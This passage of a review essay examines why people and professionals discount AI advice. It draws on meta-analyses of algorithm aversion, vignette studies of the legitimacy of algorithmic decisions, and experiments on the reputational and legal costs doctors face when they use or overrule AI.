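If people rate a recommendation from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation of their ratings is 1.5, a d of −0.21 means they rate it about 0.3 points lower when it comes from AI than when it comes from a human. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who rated the human's recommendation would give a higher score than a random person who rated the AI's about 56% of the time. With no aversion, the figure would be 50%.

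The average is a poor guide to any one situation. In their full results, posted as *Descriptive Statistics*, Zehnle and colleagues give a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the effect a new study might find, from a very strong preference for humans to a strong preference for AI. By their estimates of the spread, about a third of true effects would favour AI.

Some of the variation follows a pattern:

| Type of comparison | Average effect (d) |
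|---|---|
| The human is an expert | −0.27 |
| The human is not an expert | 0.01 |
| The AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| The AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| The AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| The AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| The AI performs better | −0.11 |

The figures for human expertise fit the claim that people believe experts are better. They also help explain Logg's results, since her participants mostly compared the algorithm with non-experts. The figures for autonomy are encouraging for decision support, because the average aversion was too small to distinguish from zero where the AI had limited autonomy. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from over 119,000 people and also found that acceptance depended on the AI's role as well as its capability.

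Aversion has also weakened. The average effect was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. For judgements of performance or competence, it moved from −0.31 to effectively zero (0.02). Behaviour and feelings still showed a small aversion in the recent studies, at −0.19 and −0.17. If a belief in human superiority were the only cause, all three should have weakened together. However, these averages come from different experiments, and the tasks may have changed along with the attitudes.

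Valenzuela describes the decline as especially marked since 2022 in *Not all AI is created equal*, an article about the research from her university, Esade. But the studies end in 2023, so they contain little evidence about the chatbots and other AI tools people have used since then. Only 5% of the effects came from field settings, and most of the research was about consumers, so −0.21 is not a sound estimate of how much doctors or judges discount AI today.

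Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, studied when people prefer AI. They collected 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 situations, from cancer diagnosis to fraud detection (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Coders rated whether people would think AI more capable than humans in each situation, and whether people would think the situation called for personal treatment (MIT Sloan, *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*).

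People preferred AI where it seemed more capable *and* personal treatment seemed unnecessary, with an average effect of 0.27. Examples include predicting a product's sales and detecting fraud. In all other situations, they preferred humans, with an average effect of −0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks this down further, after removing eight extreme results:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
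|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

A belief in human superiority easily explains the two results in the bottom row. The −0.43 is harder to explain, because people in those situations supposedly thought AI was more capable but still wanted a human. They may have thought AI was better in general but worse at handling their own unusual case, which would still be a belief about accuracy. Or they may have wanted a person to deal with them, however accurate the machine was. The meta-analysis can't separate these possibilities, partly because coders rated the situations and nobody asked the original participants what they believed.

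People involved in the same decision can also disagree about how much personal treatment it needs. In an example from MIT Sloan, a recruiter sees sorting CVs as an impersonal task that AI does well, while the applicants see their applications as very personal. A professional may therefore be more open to AI than the people she makes decisions about.

The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger when the AI was a physical robot, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest toward robots, with an effect of −0.83. Only 13 of Zehnle's 440 effects involved robots, so the choice of studies could easily account for the difference. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about results for narrow categories.

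### Judging advice and acting on it

People may also respond differently when they have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated experiments in which participants only evaluated advice from those in which they had to decide whether to follow it. Participants who only evaluated the advice rated AI and human content about equally, but those who had to decide generally preferred human advice. A person might judge an AI health plan to be as good as a human adviser's and still be less willing to adopt it.

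This fits Zehnle's recent studies, in which judgements of competence were neutral but behaviour was not. It is another reason not to measure doctors' reliance on AI advice by their opinions of it.

People's preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance. The implication for professionals is unclear. A decision may feel more distant to a radiologist than to her patient because she doesn't have the disease, but she has to sign the report and is responsible for it.

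### When the belief is a mistake

A preference for human experts isn't a bias if the experts are better. To call it a bias, researchers need to know how the human and the AI compare on the task, and the person choosing needs some way to know as well. For 275 of the 440 effects that Zehnle and colleagues collected, the researchers recorded no information on relative performance. Participants in those studies had to guess, and it was often sensible to guess that a doctor would outperform an unfamiliar program.

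*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI and human advisers, describes an experiment in which people chose human advisers to identify a person's emotion from a photograph and AI advisers to do sums. Those choices were reasonable at the time, although AI has since become better at reading emotions.

The studies with known performance are more informative. Aversion was weaker when the AI performed equally well (−0.23) than when it performed worse (−0.53), so people respond to accuracy. But the average effect was still slightly negative when the AI performed better (−0.11). If people cared only about accuracy and believed what they were told, the effect would be about zero for equal performance, and they would clearly prefer the AI when it performed better. With only 35 effects in the better-performance group, the true average could be slightly above zero, but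 a large preference for AI is unlikely.

Even this doesn't prove that people were biased, because participants may have doubted the stated accuracy, sometimes with good reason. That explanation fits Dietvorst's airline study less well, because participants saw the results themselves. Their forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's, and about nine in ten of those who saw both sets of results saw the model outperform them. Many of them still bet on their own forecasts and lost money as a result.

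The same belief can also become mistaken as AI improves. Meehl's formulas could outperform experts at predictions from recorded facts, but they couldn't examine a mole or discuss a patient's symptoms, so people were right to think doctors were better at those tasks. AI has since matched or passed experts at many more tasks. According to MIT Sloan, AI diagnoses skin cancer at least as well as people do, but people are still reluctant to rely on it. A dermatologist who decided ten years ago that she was better than software may have been right, but she needs newer evidence to justify that opinion now.

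She also needs a record of her own results. A tool that beats the average dermatologist may not beat an excellent one, and she can't learn which she is from studies of average performance. Her confidence is a poor substitute for that record, as the national security professionals' forecasts suggest.

If people distrusted algorithms only because they believed human experts were better, good evidence of an algorithm's accuracy should persuade most of them to use it. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. A significant number moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but a significant number didn't. Some of those who stayed with the human may have doubted the information, while others may have objected for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

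## The case that people doubt AI's standing to guide the decision

Some people keep choosing human judgement even after seeing an algorithm do better. They may doubt that a machine should guide the decision at all. A judge might accept that a risk score predicts reoffending better than she does but still think it wrong for the score to influence how long someone spends in prison.

Most experiments on this doubt tested members of the public, and many concerned decisions that AI makes alone. This limits how well the results can explain why professionals discount AI advice.

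### What makes a procedure legitimate

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition, under which an organisation's actions are legitimate if people generally see them as "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of their society. The psychologist Tom Tyler defines legitimacy more narrowly, saying that an authority is legitimate if people feel obliged to obey it whether or not they gain by doing so. Suchman's definition fits decision support better, because a doctor has no duty to obey a diagnostic tool but can still ask whether it is proper for the tool to influence her.

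Tyler's work also belongs to the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people accept decisions more readily when the process is fair, even if they lose. A fair process is neutral, treats people with respect, and gives them a voice, meaning a chance to put their case. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, describe two explanations for why people care about fair process. One is that it helps catch mistakes, and the other is that it shows people that they count. Earlier research gives the second explanation some support, since people thought a procedure fairer if they had a say, even when it came too late to change the decision.

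AI can sometimes increase perceived legitimacy. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a display showed those experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display raised perceived legitimacy, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their own preferences.

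Political scientists divide legitimacy into who has a say (input), how the decision is made (throughput) and how good the result is (output). An accurate score for use in parole decisions could face an objection on each count:

- **Input:** A company and a few officials chose what the score predicts and which data it uses. Prisoners, victims and voters had no part in this, and greater accuracy wouldn't give them one.
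- **Throughput:** The parole board can't tell a prisoner why his score is high, so he can't dispute it. This would still be true if the score were correct.
- **Output:** Accuracy matters most here, but it isn't enough. The score might be right in 90% of cases and make most of its mistakes about one ethnic group, or it might accurately predict arrests for minor offences when the board cares about violence.

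*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar division and applies it to hiring. Even if an AI system recommends applicants from every group at the same rate, there is still a problem if applicants have no way to correct its results, or if disabled people were shut out of its development. An open and user-friendly process also doesn't make up for one group doing badly year after year.

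### Decisions by firms

Researchers can use a factorial vignette survey to study why people find an algorithmic decision improper. Each person reads many short scenarios whose details the researchers vary at random, and gives each scenario a single rating. The researchers then use regression to estimate how much each detail changed the ratings. This avoids asking people directly for their reasons, which many might not know, or might answer with whatever sounds best.

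Martin and Waldman ran nine such surveys with US crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. In each survey, between 384 and 538 people rated their agreement with "This decision is legitimate" on a slider from −100 to +100. The scenarios covered online adverts, music suggestions, video removals, hiring and insurance claims. Depending on the survey, the scenarios also varied in whether the result was good or bad for the person affected, whether the program had used an irrelevant factor, and what safeguard the firm offered.

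People saw AI decisions as less legitimate when the decisions were important. With no other details given, decisions about hiring and insurance scored 47 points lower than those about adverts and music. In another survey, decisions with bad results scored 44 points lower than those with good results. Using race lowered scores even more, from an average of +33 to −34 for decisions with good results.

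These penalties also applied to human decisions. In the one survey of the nine that attributed the decisions to people, the average rating was −17, compared with −21 in the matching survey about computer programs. A decision's importance lowered ratings by 26 points for human decisions and 23 for computer decisions, while the use of race lowered them by 40 and 42. Respondents mostly objected to how the firm had decided and what was at stake, and the use of a computer added little to their objections.

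The safeguards had surprisingly small effects. Martin and Waldman used a notice that a computer program had made the decision as their baseline. In the survey that gave no results and no irrelevant factors, the other safeguards compared with it as follows:

| Safeguard | Change in rating compared with a notice |
|---|---|
| The person can appeal to a review board | +4.5 |
| An outside firm audits the system for bias every year | −3.0 |
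| A professional oversees the automated decision | −6.5 |
| The firm did an impact assessment | −6.6 |

The table can't show whether a notice is better than no safeguard, but comparing whole surveys gives a rough idea. When scenarios otherwise described only the decision, the average rating was 26 with no safeguard and 19 when each scenario included one of the five. Mentioning a safeguard may have alerted people to a risk they hadn't considered. Martin and Waldman also suggest that people may discount procedures that seem to serve the firm's own interests, and that most of these safeguards promise too little. A notice gives a rejected applicant no action to take, and an impact assessment evaluates the whole system, so neither helps with her own case.

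An appeal does help with her case. It raised the average rating of decisions with bad results from −4 to +18, but made almost no difference to those with good results. Decisions that used race stayed well below zero even with an appeal.

### Decisions by public bodies

*Governing algorithmic decisions*, also by Waldman and Martin, used this method to study decisions about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services and parole. This time every scenario included an error rate, from 10% to 50%. A group of 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and another 305 rated decisions by officials.

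| Change in the scenario | Effect on algorithmic decisions | Effect on human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Parole instead of potholes | −13.6 | −9.8 |
| Health services instead of potholes | −13.3 | −12.0 |
| General data from people's web browsing, instead of data gathered for the decision | −8.3 | −22.8 |
| Each extra 10 percentage points of mistakes | −10.8 | −14.8 |
| Neither notice nor oversight, instead of notice | −23.0 | Not applicable |
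| Oversight by a professional, instead of notice | +11.1 | Not applicable |

Accuracy clearly mattered, as algorithmic decisions averaged +18 when 10% were wrong and −26 when half were. But oversight mattered too. Having a professional overseer, compared with having neither notice nor oversight, made a difference of 34 points, about as much as cutting the error rate by 32 percentage points.

Respondents rated algorithmic decisions with professional oversight at +9 on average and decisions that officials made alone at −9, so they didn't object to algorithms as such. They also punished officials more than algorithms for the same rate of mistakes, the opposite of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. This may be because Dietvorst's participants watched the errors happen and had money at stake, whereas these respondents only read the error rate as a percentage.

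Human oversight added 19 points for parole but only 2 for potholes, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. People apparently want a human involved when a decision could change someone's life, and these are also the decisions where AI support is most controversial.

In the two sets of surveys, oversight improved ratings of public bodies but not of firms, possibly because every public scenario mentioned mistakes, which gave the overseer something to correct. Notices also appeared more valuable in the public study, but there they were compared with a statement that the organisation neither told citizens about the program nor supervised it. That sounds like concealment, so a scenario that didn't mention notices might have scored better.

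### Politicians, an algorithm, or both

An experiment on the European Union's budget measured input, throughput and output legitimacy separately. In April 2019, 572 people from a volunteer research panel in Germany each read about one of three procedures for dividing the annual budget between policy areas. Either politicians decided, an AI system decided alone, or the AI system made suggestions and politicians passed the budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the procedure differed.

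On five-point scales, the algorithm alone scored worse than the politicians on every measure. The gap was about 0.5 points for citizens' say in the decision, 0.35 for the fairness of the process, 0.2 for the chance of achieving the budget's goals and 0.35 for approval of the result. The algorithm and politicians together did about as well as politicians alone on everything except citizens' say, where they scored 0.26 points lower, even though the politicians themselves scored only 1.9 out of 5.

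AI decision support resembles the combined version, so these results suggest that AI advice needn't reduce a decision's legitimacy much if an accountable person makes the decision. But the sample was more educated than the German public, and the idea of letting an algorithm set the EU budget was hypothetical. Opposition to AI decision-making was also far from universal. In a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change, 25% of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country.

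A larger experiment concerned decisions about individuals. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Each letter was either signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letter gave no reasons, participants rated automated decisions about 0.6 points less fair than officials' decisions on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to about 0.2 points when the letter explained how the rules applied to the person's own case.

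This could mean that people want an explanation more than they want a human. Giving individual reasons raised the rating of automated decisions by about 1.2 points, twice the original gap. But even stating only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations" raised it by 0.3 points, so some of the benefit may come from appearing to give a reason.

### Accepting advice without giving up the decision

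People also seem to think an AI adviser should do less to guide their decisions than a human adviser. Yasmin Wiesenfeld and Oded Nov asked people how much guidance they wanted on health and money. According to *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI*, a blog post about the research, people wanted an AI system to set out the options and leave the choice to them, but they wanted a human expert to also recommend one.

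Wiesenfeld and Nov take this as a sign that people assign the two advisers different roles. If doctors feel the same way, they might welcome a tool that lists possible diagnoses and resent one that picks the most likely, even if both contain the same information. But the preference could also come from a belief that human experts give better recommendations. According to the blog post, many people also use AI agents that make decisions for them, whatever they say they want.

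Reluctance tends to grow as AI moves from advising to acting. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between AI advisers and then considered the same advisers for tasks with more autonomy. More of them chose no adviser for those tasks, and people weren't always willing to let an AI act for them even if it shared their values. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on negotiation, 107 participants said they would prefer an AI that advised them next time, and 47 preferred one that negotiated for them, although having the AI negotiate had produced the best results overall. Many who chose the adviser mentioned its effectiveness, while some who wanted no AI mentioned control. One participant who wanted no AI gave a reason based on accuracy: "I feel I can make better decisions on my own."

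The standing of the institution behind the advice may also matter. In *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, Jonaityte (2026) designed an experiment in which everyone receives the same investment recommendation, labelled as coming from either a bank or an independent provider. She predicts that people will follow the bank more closely, but the February 2026 draft describes its results as "simulated placeholders". Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a bank's name suggests competence and accountability as well as a right to advise.

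### Wider social concerns

Some objections to AI advice are mainly about its effects beyond the case at hand. A professional may think a tool's advice is right for a particular patient or applicant and still dislike what its widespread use would do to other people.

**Unequal treatment** is a common worry. Martin and Waldman cite a 2018 survey in which roughly six in ten people were concerned that algorithmic decisions would be biased and unfair, and two-thirds found algorithmic hiring and financial scoring unacceptable. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. That question covered decision support as well as automated decisions, but it didn't measure how many of those people were worried about bias.

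**Loss of appeal** is the fear that nobody will be able to reconsider a decision once a computer has influenced it. It is harder to measure how many people have this fear than how much they value an appeal. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, offering human review after a rejection made job seekers about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring system. An independent bias audit, which protects groups but doesn't give individuals a second review, added only 7 points.

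One concern is the **concentration of power** in the companies that supply AI. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance doesn't establish a company's right to set the rules. His main example is social media, which gave far more people a chance to publish but still led to bitter disputes about why a few firms should decide what others see. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions to remove posts and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a firm's use of its power fairer but can't justify the firm having that power. A hospital that used one supplier's model for most of its diagnoses could face the same objection, however accurate the model was. Abiri's argument is based on history and legal theory, so it doesn't show how many people share the concern.

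**Loss of work and skill** affects professionals most directly. In a 2025 Pew survey that Wang and colleagues cite, US workers were more worried than hopeful about AI in the workplace. Another concern is that radiologists who rarely read scans unaided will become worse at noticing when the tool is wrong. A more accurate tool could add to this problem by giving them less reason to practise.

How much these concerns matter depends on the setting. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis. They are more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. Trust in the institution also matters, so a patient's opinion of a diagnostic tool may depend partly on how much they trust the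 health system.

### Whether legitimacy is accuracy in disguise

Someone may insist on a human overseer or a right to appeal only because they expect the AI to make mistakes and want a person to catch them. Their doubts would then be about accuracy rather than legitimacy, and a more accurate system would remove them.

Several findings fit this explanation. Legitimacy ratings fell as error rates rose, and appeals helped most after bad results. In the EU experiment, people thought the algorithm less likely to achieve the budget's goals, even though it had produced the same budget. Henning and Langenbach's participants hardly distinguished between the result and the procedure. They rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment separately, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

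Doubts about an AI's legitimacy could also lead people to doubt its competence. A person who thinks an algorithm has no right to set a budget may then assume that it will do the job badly.

Wang and colleagues varied accuracy and procedure independently to separate their effects. They recruited 1,919 US job seekers, who each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether a human made the decision, whether there was an independent audit, and whether applicants could get an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, or an appeal.

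Applicants valued an appeal about the same whether errors were rare or common. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more as the error rate rose. For example, if appeals rescue half of those wrongly rejected, they help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10% and 15 in every 100 when it is 30%, so an appeal should be worth three times as much at the higher rate. The data rule out a change of more than 3 percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates, compared with an average effect of 16 points. The option of a human evaluation from the start passed the same test, and the audit passed a slightly looser one.

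Human involvement had a larger effect than any of these. It made applicants 27 points more likely to choose a system, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Its value varied more across error rates than that of the appeal, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it rose with the number of mistakes.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule it out entirely. Even the best system in the experiment wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, so there were still plenty of mistakes for appeals to correct. People may also want appeals as protection against mistakes without working out how much protection they get.

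People can also prefer human advice for a third reason, its emotional appeal. In *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment on investment advice, involving a human adviser made AI-based advice more persuasive. Further analysis suggested that the human mostly made the advice more emotionally appealing, rather than making clients think it was better. That counts against accuracy as the explanation, but emotional appeal is hardly a judgement about legitimacy either, since a client can enjoy dealing with a person without thinking it improper for a computer to advise her.

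### Citizens and professionals

The participants in the legitimacy experiments were mainly crowdworkers, job seekers and members of the German public, who answered questions about decisions that affect citizens, customers or applicants. A professional who uses AI decision support is in a different position because she makes the decision, has training of her own, and is usually not the person the decision affects.

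Employers and job applicants seem increasingly divided over AI in hiring. Wang and colleagues cite surveys of human resources professionals in which the share of US organisations using AI for that work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, despite applicants' objections. In another survey they cite, 88% of executives agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their CVs don't exactly match the job description. Organisations can evidently adopt a system they know is flawed and unpopular. But we can infer little from adoption about whether recruiters think it proper to follow the system's advice.

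The evidence from professionals at work is much more limited, and most of it concerns practical problems, such as those the breast radiologists and the Kenyan clinical officers complained about. The lawyer who objected that nobody can cross-examine a risk score was questioning its legitimacy, but one interview can't show how many lawyers agree.

Citizens' doubts may still affect what professionals do. Henning and Langenbach suggest that officials who expect the public to distrust an automated procedure may decline to introduce it, even if it would be beneficial. A doctor could likewise ignore a tool in an individual case because she doesn't want to tell a patient that a computer influenced the diagnosis. In a survey, her behaviour would look like a personal objection to AI, although she was anticipating her patient's objection.

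The public's preference for human oversight could have a similar effect. Oversight achieves little if the overseer accepts every recommendation, so a conscientious professional may feel she must reach her own view and be ready to defend it. She might then give the AI's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, even if she doesn't believe her judgment is better.

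## What using AI costs the professional

A professional can believe AI advice is accurate, see nothing wrong with using it, and still avoid it because other people will judge her for it. Colleagues may think less of a doctor who consults AI, patients may go elsewhere, and a court may later ask why she followed the advice or rejected it. If she ignores the tool for these reasons, she is protecting herself, but a manager looking at her usage figures would probably conclude that she distrusts it.

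If self-protection is the cause, her use of the tool should depend on who can see her using it, even when the tool and her opinion of it stay the same.

### How colleagues rate doctors who use AI

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians think less of a colleague who uses AI. They recruited 276 clinicians, mostly physicians, at the US health system Johns Hopkins Medicine. Each read one of three versions of a story in which a physician sees a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. The recommendation was the same in every version, but the physician either used no AI, used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT) as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify the decision.

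| Average rating of the physician | No AI | AI to verify | AI as the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence as a doctor (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience provided (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Using AI as the main tool lowered the skill rating by about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. The rating was the average of two closely correlated answers, one about whether the drug recommendation was appropriate, so the clinicians apparently thought less of an identical recommendation when AI was involved.

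The same clinicians rated generative AI as only slightly useful for making assessments accurate, at 4.30 on a seven-point scale. They gave 4.96 to a version customised for their own hospitals. An observer can find a tool useful and still think its user is less skilled, because the observer can credit the tool with the good decision. A lower skill rating may be partly fair for a doctor who lets software decide. It is harder to justify for a doctor who makes her own decision and then checks it with the software, but her rating was still almost a full point lower.

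Yang and colleagues invited about 4,000 clinicians, and the few who answered may have had unusually strong opinions. The story also told them little else about the doctor, whereas real colleagues know something of each other's records. Still, doctors depend on each other for referrals, so even a much smaller loss of reputation could matter.

### How the public rates them

Patients also seem to rate doctors lower for using AI, though the drop is smaller. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some didn't mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when it was used for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment.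 Ratings of competence, trustworthiness and empathy were also lower when AI was mentioned, but most of the effects were small.

People thought the doctor who used AI administrative software was less competent and less empathetic, even though such software has little to do with whether a diagnosis is right. They seem to have judged the doctor as a person, not only the quality of AI advice.

*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still found the penalty in a similar experiment with 1,030 US adults in November 2025. When an advertisement said that a doctor used AI for diagnosis and treatment, people were less willing to book an appointment or follow the doctor's treatment plan, and they would pay less for a consultation. The comparison advertisement said the doctor "never" used AI, so the appeal of that promise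 may explain part of the difference. The penalty was larger among people under 45. That analysis wasn't planned in advance, but it doesn't support the hope that the penalty will disappear as patients become more familiar with AI.

Real patients know more about their doctor than an advertisement tells them, and many never learn whether she consulted AI. A doctor who worries about her reputation can therefore use AI privately instead of giving it up. If she uses a chatbot on her own phone and ignores the hospital's tool, surveys and usage records may disagree.

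### Whether being watched changes behaviour

The rating experiments show what observers think, but not whether professionals act on the fear of being judged. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers act on that fear by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each worker chose a category, saw the AI's recommendation, and could switch to it if the two differed. All the workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

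They also knew that a human resources specialist would score them, and that 30% of them would get a second job at twice the pay. Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had been told to judge them on how accurate they were likely to be at the same task with the same AI help, so they had no official reason to hide their reliance on it.

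Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better, and they were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

This is good evidence that people give up accuracy to protect their image, but image wasn't the main reason they underused the AI. A worker who accepted every recommendation would have scored 85%. Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible scored 8.6 points below that, and those whose reliance was private scored 5.9 points below. Being watched accounts for about a third of the 8.6-point shortfall.

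Almog describes the workers' choice with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that a worker's own answer is right and *κ* the chance that the AI's is. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the evaluator also penalises reliance, she should switch only when

*p* < *κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. Almog estimated the penalty by asking returning workers to score other people's records. On average, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which makes *λ* about one-third. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right, a worker who expects to face such evaluators should switch only if she is less than about 52% sure of her own answer. The evaluators' own pay depended on the future accuracy of the people they scored highly, so they had a financial reason to ignore reliance, and they penalised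 it anyway.

A third group of workers knew that the specialist had heard about their strong record on the platform, but they still relied on the AI less than workers whose reliance was private. They seem to have feared mainly that they would look unsure of themselves. Almog let workers choose which quality their public feedback would emphasise, and the share who chose "confidence in your own judgment" more than doubled when the feedback would also mention their AI use.

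Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found that people relied less on AI when others could see them doing so, even with no money or job at stake. Neither experiment tested people in established professions. A senior radiologist may feel secure enough to ignore what others think, or she may care more than a freelancer would because she will work with the same colleagues for years.

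### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed with AI

Courts usually become involved only after a patient has come to harm, and they can ask what the AI found. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues recruited 1,334 US adults as mock jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The results for the brain bleed come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, and from a summary by Xi and Shroff (2025), *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*:

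| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, so an AI that also missed the bleed did little to protect the radiologist unless jurors learned its error rate. Jurors were much more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found the bleed. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern, with 79% siding with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

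Jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had dismissed a correct alarm if they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI is perfect and sympathise more with the doctor when they learn it isn't. This explanation fits the result for false alarms, but it fits the 34% less well, because a tool that is wrong in only 1% of its all-clears sounds very reliable. Jurors may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see because such a good tool had missed it.

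The radiologist's workflow also affected jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up in which 282 mock jurors read about the brain bleed again. This time the AI always found the bleed, and the radiologist always rejected the finding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

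Jurors probably thought that a single reading was careless. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that it may look like passive deference to the machine, but that seems less likely because the radiologist had overruled the machine. The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment, which suggests that reading the scan independently first could remove most of the extra risk. The breast radiologists who dismissed their tool's marks already worked in this order. It takes more time, though, and AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

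These mock jurors read short summaries, heard no expert witnesses, and didn't deliberate, so the percentages aren't forecasts of real verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more reliable.

### Why liability favours agreement

Suppose an AI tool flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist. If she dismisses the alarm and the patient turns out to have a bleed, the record will show that the AI was right and she was wrong. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan, some anxiety and perhaps a bill, but is unlikely to sue. It is therefore safer for her to accept the alarm even when she thinks it is probably false. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, told Penn State that the patient and the health system then pay for her caution.

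Legal scholars had feared the opposite problem with treatment advice. They expected malpractice law to deter doctors from following AI recommendations that depart from standard care, because the law tends to favour such care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on US adults in 2020. Each participant read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the same dose or the other one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

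In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
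|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Doctors got higher ratings when the AI had agreed with them, although the difference was negligible when German adults judged the non-standard dose. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, doctors who gave the standard dose instead were not rated clearly higher than those who followed the advice. Among US adults in 2023, for example, doctors who refused the advice scored 5.03 and those who followed it scored 5.16, a difference that could be chance.

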